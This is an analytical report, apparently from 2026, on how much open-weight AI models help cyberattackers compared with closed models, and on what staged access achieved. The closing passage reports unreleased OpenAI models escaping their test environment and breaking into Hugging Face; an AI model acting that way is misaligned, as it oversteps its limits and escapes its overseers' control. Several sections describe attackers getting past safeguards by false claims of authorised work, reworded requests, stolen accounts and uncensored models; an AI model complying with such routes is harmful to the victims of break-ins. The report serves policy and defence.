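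The finding that novices gained little from frameworks is only weak evidence about open-weight models. Novices were held back partly by a lack of technical skill, which AI agents can supply, and partly by the difficulty of running a criminal business, which agents haven't removed. Figures on how much sooner attacks begin once an exploit appears are also a weak guide, because each exploit concerns one flaw and a model can search for many. Takedowns are somewhat more informative. They suggest that cooperative hosting providers can disrupt abuse, but a hidden model is harder to find than a Cobalt Strike server.

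The controls that depended on Fortra's ownership of Cobalt Strike don't carry over to public weights. There is no cracked copy to report to a host and no customer number to trace. There is also no delay before a cracked version appears, because anyone can download the current version on the day it is released.

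## Who has gained from AI models in attacks so far?

AI models have helped attackers at every skill level, including at least one who broke into companies while leaving most of the technical work to an agent. Experienced attackers have generally done more with them than beginners have. Most documented cases involve closed models, and confirmed attacks with open-weight models are rare. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 has built working exploits and completed simulated attacks in tests, so a lack of ability no longer explains why such attacks are rare.

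### RAND's trial with chatbots

The best controlled evidence about people comes from a randomised trial by RAND, a research organisation that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) commissioned to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Only half of the participants could use AI. Those participants had leading closed models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the models as chatbots, so they could ask for advice or code but had to carry out the attack themselves.

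The trial had three attack chains, each a series of tasks that made up a complete attack. The tasks covered network operations, weaknesses in operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Participants had eight hours.

AI made no clear difference to whether people completed a chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with a technical background. These differences were generally too small to rule out chance. If half of the participants were novices, for example, about 39 novices would have had AI and 39 would not, and seven extra completions would account for the 18-point gap.

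Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given novices enough basic knowledge or motivation to get started. Novices who completed a challenge with AI were also 2.2 times faster than those who completed it without AI, though this could again be due to chance.

The trial may understate what the same chatbots could have done without restrictions. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times.

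### The same challenges with an agent

These results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to two newer closed models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets a model run commands and write software on a computer. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that almost every participant had failed to solve in eight hours. Using the models cost less than $20 in total.

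The researchers gave Claude Code simple instructions that required no real knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a process stopped responding. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now complete these challenges. That conclusion is reasonable, but they didn't repeat the trial with new participants. The retest measured how little skill a user needs to run the agent, but some novices might still give up while installing it or fail to notice that it was stuck.

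Since the first study, the models had improved, and they now carried out the attack instead of advising a person. The retest can't show how much each change contributed, but both are available to users of open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, were similar to those of Opus 4.6. UK AISI found the same on narrow tasks, but on longer simulated attacks GLM-5.2 performed more like the older Opus 4.5. An open-weight model could therefore probably have solved at least some of RAND's challenges by that summer.

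In the retest, no defenders watched for the agent, blocked accounts it had taken over or removed its access, so it didn't matter how easy its activity was to detect. This was closer to the situation at Ireland's health service, where nobody followed up the alerts, than at the Department of Health, where investigators stopped the attackers. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include people who can detect the attack and respond.

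One model also used progress that a different model had left behind on a target, which saved time and money, so at least one of the results looks slightly better than it should. This also suggests a danger for organisations that clean up badly after a break-in, since the next intruder's agent may find the old way in.

### An attacker who left the work to Claude

The clearest real case of novice uplift came to light because the attacker carelessly ran his AI agents on a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's entire working directory and passed it to the research group OALABS. The researchers recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions, which document the breach of at least 14 companies, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. He used only closed models. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers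 Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* explains that he used Claude Code for most of the attacks and made limited use of OpenAI's Codex.

His instructions were often as vague as "recon this". Claude then examined the target's internet-facing services, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, checked that it had access and collected data. With Metasploit, he would have had to make most of those choices himself.

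He had some experience. His copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer, and his files contained several other stolen copies, so he seems to have regularly taken over other people's installations. He was much worse at protecting himself. He asked Claude to help edit his CV, which included his full name and education, and later revealed his home internet address while investigating a possible break-in of one of his machines.

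The logs don't show that he made any money. Claude wrote a report on each successful attack with an estimate of what the data might be worth, and he eventually obtained a list of ways to profit, including extortion and selling access. As with JadePuffer, making money seems to have been harder than breaking in.

Investigators of framework abuse reported few, if any, novices who got this far. But we can't tell from one case how common such attackers are. We know about this attacker because he left his logs on someone else's computer. We don't know how many people with the same tools failed, or did better and stayed hidden.

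### What beginners and experts did with the same tools

The Cisco Talos study of attackers' recorded requests covers more people. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* says that the attackers used mostly closed models, some apparently through stolen company accounts. Cisco Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determined how much they got from AI. Unskilled users produced working malware with limited functions and struggled to improve it. Skilled users built effective systems for breaking into networks, or for finding previously unknown flaws that they could report or sell.

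Three of the cases show how uneven the help could be:

- **A novice with a botnet:** One attacker with little understanding of programming used a model to write a tool for knocking websites offline. He seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions already. He got a basic version, but then had trouble with almost every change, partly because the model began to object.
- **An experienced bulk mailer:** Another operator knew how email companies judge senders but couldn't build the software he wanted. AI built and ran a platform for testing tens of millions of old addresses. One of its authentication features never worked, Gmail began limiting the messages, and the AI spent much of its time fixing faults it had introduced.
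- **A capable intruder with weak programming skills:** A French-speaking attacker used an AI tool to turn public research on React2Shell, a critical flaw in widely used web software, into a system for stealing passwords and access keys. Axios reports that the attacker scanned 9,180 internet-facing machines and took credentials and source code from 54 of them.

The second and third people are hard to place at a single skill level because each was competent at one part of the work and weak at another. AI supplied the missing part. A criminal group would previously have filled that gap by hiring a programmer or downloading a framework, so these two people's gain most resembles competent-group uplift. The French speaker's system also depended on exploit code that researchers had published, and AI turned that code into a tool he could run against thousands of machines.

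Experienced users had a similar advantage in a large hacking contest. Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, ran the three-day, 36-challenge event in November 2025 and compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that AI made elite teams 4.1 times faster and teams overall 1.4 times faster. Less skilled teams had weaker results, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026).

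Teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have been better to begin with. The contest doesn't directly contradict RAND's retest. An agent can help a novice do something they couldn't do before and still help an expert more, because the expert can tell when the agent has gone wrong. The models in the contest were also several months older than those in the retest, and the user's skill may matter less since then.

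### Spies, hacktivists and thieves with closed models

Developers of closed models have the best view of their own users. In a threat report from September, Anthropic (2026) describes campaigns by a hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker), several financially motivated individuals and a state spy. Each used Claude to attack multiple victims. Anthropic says that even a year earlier these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. The hacktivist used stolen access keys, so the usage was billed to somebody else's account.

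In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about thirty targets, with few successes. The group was already skilled, so its main gain was probably saved effort. Using Claude didn't help it hide, because Anthropic could see the activity.

The September report also says that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. When investigators dealt with frameworks, a well-built custom tool suggested a group with money and programmers, but a novice may now have one too. This makes it harder to tell the three kinds of uplift apart by the traces they should leave, and some attacks that look like the work of a competent group may come from one person with an AI agent.

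### Which attacks used open-weight models?

The best-established attack with an open-weight model happened a year before GLM-5.3. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported that attackers had emailed government bodies a program called LAMEHUG. The program contained written descriptions of what the attackers wanted to do and sent them to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model turned the descriptions into Windows commands that gathered information about the infected computer and copied documents. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state group APT28.

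The attackers behind LAMEHUG probably gained little from using a model, because any competent programmer could have written those commands in advance. Having a model write them may have made the program harder to recognise, or the attackers may have been experimenting. The program reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so they also gave up much of the privacy that open weights offer.

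The other evidence is less certain. Cisco Talos saw one attacker switch from a restricted model to an "uncensored" version, which completed the task. Uncensored versions are usually altered open-weight models, so this one probably was too. JadePuffer's agent left evidence of several models, which is not enough to classify the attack as open-weight.

Some attackers have tried to run their tools on other people's model servers. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs, a security research group, caught three operators using decoy servers that it had deliberately left open:

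- One connected Strix, an AI penetration testing agent, to a decoy running Ollama and told it to attack a French auction site. Repeated attempts to restart it suggest that a person was at the controls. Zenity blocked the attack.
- Another connected HexStrike AI, which gives a model access to 150 security tools including Metasploit. This operator seemed to be testing the arrangement and named no target.
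- The third used a Codex agent with instructions for analysing how websites work. It connected through LiteLLM, a program that can relay requests to closed models as well as open ones.

Ollama runs open-weight models, so the operators in the first two cases were apparently trying to use such models. None of the three cases is a confirmed break-in. The security blog mbgsec describes searches for exposed model servers from two internet addresses already known for attempts to exploit software flaws. The attackers requested models from every major family, including closed ones such as GPT-4o and Claude and open-weight ones such as Llama and Qwen. They seem to have wanted free access to any capable model, with no particular interest in open weights.

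The table lists the main cases. Its last column is a judgement based on the available evidence, because none of the investigations had a comparison group.

| Case | Model | Attacker | Known result | Main uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OALABS logs | Closed | One person with little apparent skill | At least 14 companies breached | Novice |
| React2Shell, Talos study | Not named | Capable intruder, weaker programmer | 54 systems robbed of data | Competent-group |
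| Claude Code espionage, 2025 | Closed | Chinese state-sponsored group | A few of about 30 targets breached | Expert |
| JadePuffer, 2026 | Several, type unclear | Unknown | Data encrypted, no workable ransom | Possibly novice |
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Open-weight, hosted | Probably APT28 | Government bodies targeted | Small |
| Strix on a decoy server, 2026 | Apparently open-weight | Unknown | Attack blocked | None shown |

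Closed models dominate these cases partly because of how investigators find them. Cisco Talos and OALABS both worked from the records of attackers who mostly used closed models, and Anthropic can report only on Claude. Private use of an open-weight model is much harder to see, and investigators on the victim's side usually can't tell which model wrote a script. Attacks using open-weight models are therefore almost certainly undercounted, by an unknown amount.

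Attackers may also have had little reason to switch to open-weight models. Closed models were better for most of this period, and attackers could use them for free through stolen accounts. As long as that continues, an attacker without an open-weight model can often use a stronger closed one, so publishing weights probably helps attackers mainly by giving them privacy.

Saxe expects organised crime to gain the most from private agents over time. He argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so the gain would come from help with many tasks at once, such as breaking in, keeping access and spreading through a network. This would repeat the pattern with Cobalt Strike, but it is still a forecast, because none of the confirmed open-weight cases involves a ransomware gang.

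### What GLM-5.3 can do in tests

Tests give a better idea of what open-weight models could contribute, since testers know which model they are using. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and held back the weights for two weeks after announcing it in August. Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, report the company's own scores. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws in code, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, well below Mythos 5's 78.0%.

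Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model it had announced in April. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview built 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A gap of six could easily be chance, even if every attempt were independent. So on this test, an openly available model roughly matched one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release less than five months earlier.

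*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concludes from Anthropic's tests that the model's release significantly increases what malicious attackers can do, but that defenders can benefit too. Safeguards rarely stopped attackers in the real cases involving closed models, and Anthropic found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to bypass. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and would benefit if customers or governments came to distrust Z.ai's models, so other assessments are useful. On 17 September, CAISI, which doesn't sell models, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

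On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute similarly found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reported the finding.

Irregular's tests required a longer series of actions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios, repairing its own scripts when they failed. In those three, it started from a foothold in one application, reached services inside a simulated network and coordinated work across several machines. Cobalt Strike had been most useful to ransomware gangs in these middle stages of an intrusion, but in Irregular's tests the model chose the steps.

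In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. Irregular found that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it reviewed. A model that remembers the original code can spot what the testers changed without understanding why the change is dangerous. Scores on such tests may therefore overstate how well a model finds flaws in software it has never seen. Irregular observed the same behaviour in closed models, so this doesn't necessarily inflate GLM-5.3's scores relative to theirs.

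### Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox and Chrome

The test closest to a real attack came from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. It used the "patch gap", the time between a software maker publishing the code for a fix and users receiving the update. Like the patches in older studies of exploits, the published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to build an attack using the information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out.

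GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

The researchers say they imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but they spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment where the model could work offline. The $1,000 figure is the cost of each further attack after this preparation. A novice probably couldn't pay for the preparation or do it alone, but a gang with Conti's income easily could. At $1,000 for each weekly release, a year of attacks would then cost about $52,000, slightly less than Conti spent to get Cobalt Strike.

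Those costs may not last. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October. Future attacks should be harder until somebody finds another flaw that gets past those protections.

GLM-5.3 beat one widely used browser but failed against Google's Chrome, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on each. They caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed against Chrome. How much an open-weight model helps an attacker depends heavily on how well the target is protected and how quickly its users receive fixes.

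### Did the release bring acceleration or catastrophe?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long argued for open models, thinks people exaggerated the danger. On 6 October 2026, he wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the capability threshold that had caused such alarm about Mythos, yet more than a month after its weights came out, there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that an accidental release of Mythos's own weights in April would have caused more incidents, but would have looked more like "an acceleration than a step change in risk".

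His targets included Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Anthropic had written more cautiously that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe". An increase in costly break-ins could count as severe even if no public infrastructure went down, so part of the disagreement is about what words like "severe" mean.

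The lack of a visible catastrophe is good evidence against the most extreme predictions, at least over a period of weeks, but much weaker evidence against smaller harms. Blanco confirms that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, but the attack on Ireland's health service took eight weeks from the first email to the ransomware. A group that started on the day Z.ai released the weights and worked at the same pace would not have finished by 6 October. Even after a successful attack, the victim might never learn which model the attackers had used.

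Lambert became less confident within weeks. Security researchers and software companies disclosed many critical flaws in October, which people began to call "Black October". The flaws included one known as PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a platform that companies use to store and develop code. On 25 October, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong about open-weight models.

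Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how companies maintain software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. He still expected the industry to cope but acknowledged that he isn't a security expert.

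### What can be traced to open weights in Black October?

Very little of that month's damage can be traced to open-weight models. The rise Lambert describes is mainly in disclosed flaws, and a disclosure doesn't show whether anyone used the flaw in an attack or which model helped. He also mentions a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were under strain, and a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Neither is evidence that an open-weight model was the cause, and Lambert considers cryptocurrency a poor indicator because the industry has a long history of thefts.

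Closed models could account for much of the rise in disclosures. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Reporting and fixing those flaws would increase disclosures even if no open-weight model existed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model of the autumn, can't have contributed as a downloadable model, since its weights did not come out until November.

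One flaw from that month, the unpublished Firefox flaw that GLM-5.3 used in Epoch AI's experiments, does have a clear link to open weights, and it was fixed. Others may have come from open-weight models too, since the people who find flaws don't always say what they used.

Open-weight models could also make the flaws found with closed ones more dangerous. When defenders find a flaw with a restricted model and publish the fix, an attacker can use GLM-5.3 to study the fix and attack users who haven't received it. The attacker doesn't need a model good enough to have found the flaw. Epoch AI showed that this works against Firefox, but nobody has shown that criminals were doing it in October.

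Lambert points out that the Firefox attack works only if people visit a page the attacker controls, so building the exploit is one step among several. Criminal groups already have ways to bring victims to such pages and sell what they steal, which makes a $1,000 exploit worth more to them than to a beginner with the same model.

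## What does the record predict for staged access and delayed release of weights?

The history of the frameworks suggests that staged access will delay attackers by months but won't shut them out. It also suggests that some will get in through partners or stolen accounts, and that those who can't will use the nearest substitute. Events in 2026 fit the predictions about delay and substitution fairly well. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic restricted a model of similar ability, and few of the flaws that defenders had found by then had a publicly recorded fix. There is less evidence about access through partners or stolen accounts.

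### The restrictions developers chose in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain or protect critical software. About 50 partners had access at the start and used the model to search their own code for flaws, as Davison reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another vetting scheme and sorted users into three tiers. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, describes them:

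- **Defense Access** covers incident response, malware analysis and checking flaws. Regional hospitals, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within a few days.
- **Red Team Access** adds penetration testing with the owner's permission. Only organisations can apply, and a review takes a few weeks. Anthropic still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware.
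- **Specialized Access** has the fewest blocks. It is for organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

The tiers differ greatly in what they let a user do. Anthropic tested each one on CyScenarioBench, which measures performance on multi-stage attacks. Safeguards on the generally available model blocked every attempt at the first prompt. Those under Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Those under Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, the same success rate as the model with no safeguards.

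OpenAI also makes organisations register before they use its models most capable of writing exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It runs a trusted access programme for defenders and a project called Daybreak, which gives them early use of its strongest models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June OpenAI made its specialised security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable. Permissiveness matters because defenders gain little from passing the vetting if the model still refuses their requests.

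Z.ai's restriction was temporary. When the company announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after more testing. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai initially limited the most sensitive security functions to partners and verified users. Axios reported that the company acknowledged it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after release. The licence adds little control because, by Blanco's account, only very large companies need authorisation.

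Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training rather than limiting who could use the model. The model may still have kept much of its hacking skill. Shortly before the weights came out in early November, Ament and colleagues thought, based on early test results, that the model might be better than GLM-5.3 at turning software fixes into attacks.

Other people may also be able to put back what Moonshot left out. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 in a larger set of practice environments. That was expensive work by a specialist company, but it shows how much hacking skill later training can add to an existing model.

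### What the frameworks' history leads us to expect

Vetting and licensing kept current versions of commercial frameworks from most attackers for a time. In the leaks with the most reliable dates, the leaked versions were between 11 days and 11 months old. Staged access to weights should therefore delay attackers for a similar period, but it is unlikely to keep them out permanently.

Attackers who wanted a current copy of a penetration testing framework often went through someone the seller trusted, as Conti did when it bought Cobalt Strike through a legitimate company. The equivalent routes to a restricted AI model would be its vetted users, their staff and their passwords.

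Attackers whom a seller turned away could also use a free tool such as Sliver. If the same applies to models, honest users who fail the vetting will, like the attackers, use whichever model is easiest to get.

Leaks from a restricted AI service should do less lasting damage than cracked copies of penetration testing frameworks did. Glasswing partners never hold the model's weights, so a dishonest employee can lend somebody an account but can't post the model on a forum, and Anthropic can close the account afterwards.

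Competition is a bigger threat to closed models than it was to Cobalt Strike. Empire appeared three years after Cobalt Strike went on sale, and Sliver seven years after. Several well-funded companies are now trying to match the leading closed models, and some of them publish the models they build. Better vetting of Glasswing's partners would not stop such a company, so the time competitors take to catch up is a better guide than the record of leaks to how long a restriction can last.

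### How large is the lag?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of 4 to 7 months for two 2026 models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

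The range comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks. The easiest are meant for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest eight typically require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, and GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The second kind is a simulated network attack. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. On average over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

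UK AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, since it made no special effort to maximise their performance. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's CAISI, also places GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. It combines several tests using a statistical method that accounts for each task's difficulty.

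Epoch AI measured the newer GLM-5.3 on an index that combines cybersecurity tests into one score (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, 162 for GPT-5.5 from April and 165 for Mythos Preview (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

Epoch AI and UK AISI seem to measure the lag from different points, which would explain why Epoch AI's looks longer. Epoch AI apparently counted back from October, when it published the comparison. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in late August gives about four to six months, which is within UK AISI's range.

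| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, network attack | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined tests | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
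| Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6–7 months, apparently counted from October |

The lag on cyber tasks may be somewhat longer than on AI tasks in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average general lag of four months for January to May 2026. If that figure uses release dates, the difference is small.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was the cheapest but got less far than the others. A fairer comparison pairs models on short tasks that both solved every time. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. UK AISI ran the open-weight models through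 other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. An attacker who wants privacy has to pay for hardware instead of using a provider.

Past lags are a poor guide to the next jump in ability. On ExploitBench, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21, against 57 for Mythos Preview, and UK AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos's jump. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, failed to take full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the following month, although the July result had given defenders some reason to expect a long wait for the next jump.

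### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 in 143 days

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the weights of GLM-5.3 were due on about 28 August. Staged access therefore gained about 143 days in this case, the last 14 of which came from Z.ai's own delay.

A flaw remains useful to attackers until someone has found, checked and reported it, a fix has been written, and users have installed the fix. Installation alone can take most of the available time. Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine. If users need 90 days to install a fix, only 53 of the 143 days remain for the earlier steps, and the fix has to be ready by 30 May. In older data from Kenna and Cyentia, the average repair time was roughly 60 days, which would move the deadline to 29 June.

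Most of the discoveries seem to have come too late for the earlier deadline. Partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Todd reports Anthropic's later figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them critical or high in severity. Over 90% of the discoveries came after early June if the first figure covered flaws of every severity, or about 70% of the serious ones if it covered only those.

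These are rough estimates. The later figure comes from a survey of some partners, and the programme had grown in the meantime. A company that runs its own online service can also install a fix in a day without waiting for customers.

### What defenders fixed in that time

Fewer than half of the surveyed partners told Anthropic how many flaws they had patched, so nobody knows what happened to the 129,000. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software, and Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has tracked it since it appeared in May. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives his count as of 8 September, 11 days after the weights were due. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) repeats the count with data from 2 November.

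| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed individually in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

Garrity points out that by September developers had fixed only 0.8% of the total. That comparison is harsh, because most of the findings were candidates that no person had checked. The 202 fixes are about 8% of the 2,489 ledger entries that were neither withdrawn nor duplicates.

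Even that percentage is probably too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article comparing VulnCheck's November figures with Anthropic's, found that Anthropic counted 629 flaws for which maintainers had published a fix, whether or not they had replied to the report. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects by then, so maintainers had fixed about 12% of them. The ledger also omits any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products.

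Disclosures from large organisations suggest that this unseen part could be substantial. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counts about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Software makers often disclose a flaw when they have a fix for it. The timing of the increase fits Glasswing, although other AI tools were also finding flaws by then.

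The main bottleneck in open-source software was human review. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 8 October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000. It had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are genuine applies only to the 6,376 that outside security firms had checked, about 17% of the November total.

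Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Since 26 October, his project has required reports of low and medium severity to be filed as public issues because it receives so many reports from all sources. Attackers can read public issues too, so a large number of weak reports can reduce the secrecy that staged access is meant to provide.

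Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them seems to help. KIberblick, which runs its own AI search for flaws, says it verified each of the 120 it reported and that developers have fixed 80% of them. The project is tiny by comparison and the figure is self-reported, but it suggests the same bottleneck that Anthropic describes.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic. The head start may have worked, or attackers may have had easier ways in. It may also be too early to tell, since GLM-5.3's weights had been available for only about ten weeks.

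A longer restriction might not have helped much. Between the two counts, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and marked 15 more as fixed. Fixes appear in the ledger late, so the true number is probably higher, but extra months don't help a project much if it can't review the reports it already has. Meanwhile, other people keep finding the same flaws, which Garrity thinks explains the jump in duplicates. If he is right, restricting a model doesn't keep the unfixed flaws it found secret.

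### How restricted abilities get out

Attackers already reach closed models through stolen accounts and access keys, as the hacktivist in Anthropic's September report did. Most documented cases involve models that anyone could pay to use, so we can't tell from them how well the vetted tiers resist this method. A Red Team Access account would be a more valuable target, because Anthropic's own test found that this tier blocks no more than a model without safeguards.

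Accepting a claim of permission without checking it offers almost no protection. The attacker in the OALABS logs described his break-ins as authorised red-team work. Uren (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that across more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The attacker then reworded the request and carried on. Vetting makes it harder to lie about permission because Anthropic checks the organisation first, but a criminal with an approved firm's password gets the firm's access.

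Anthropic requires vetted users to let it keep their data so that it can watch for misuse. This gives Anthropic evidence that sellers of penetration testing frameworks never had. Anthropic also planned an option under which it would keep no data from some customers, and how much evidence it still has will depend on the safeguards that come with that option.

In the clearest case of a restricted model reaching an outside victim, the model got out of its developer's own test environment rather than being stolen. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July included at least one that the company had not released. OpenAI was running them without the usual safeguards and had switched off the monitoring meant to catch an agent leaving the test environment, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in the one program that connected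 the environment to the internet. Penetration testing frameworks offer no precedent for this, because they do nothing without an operator.

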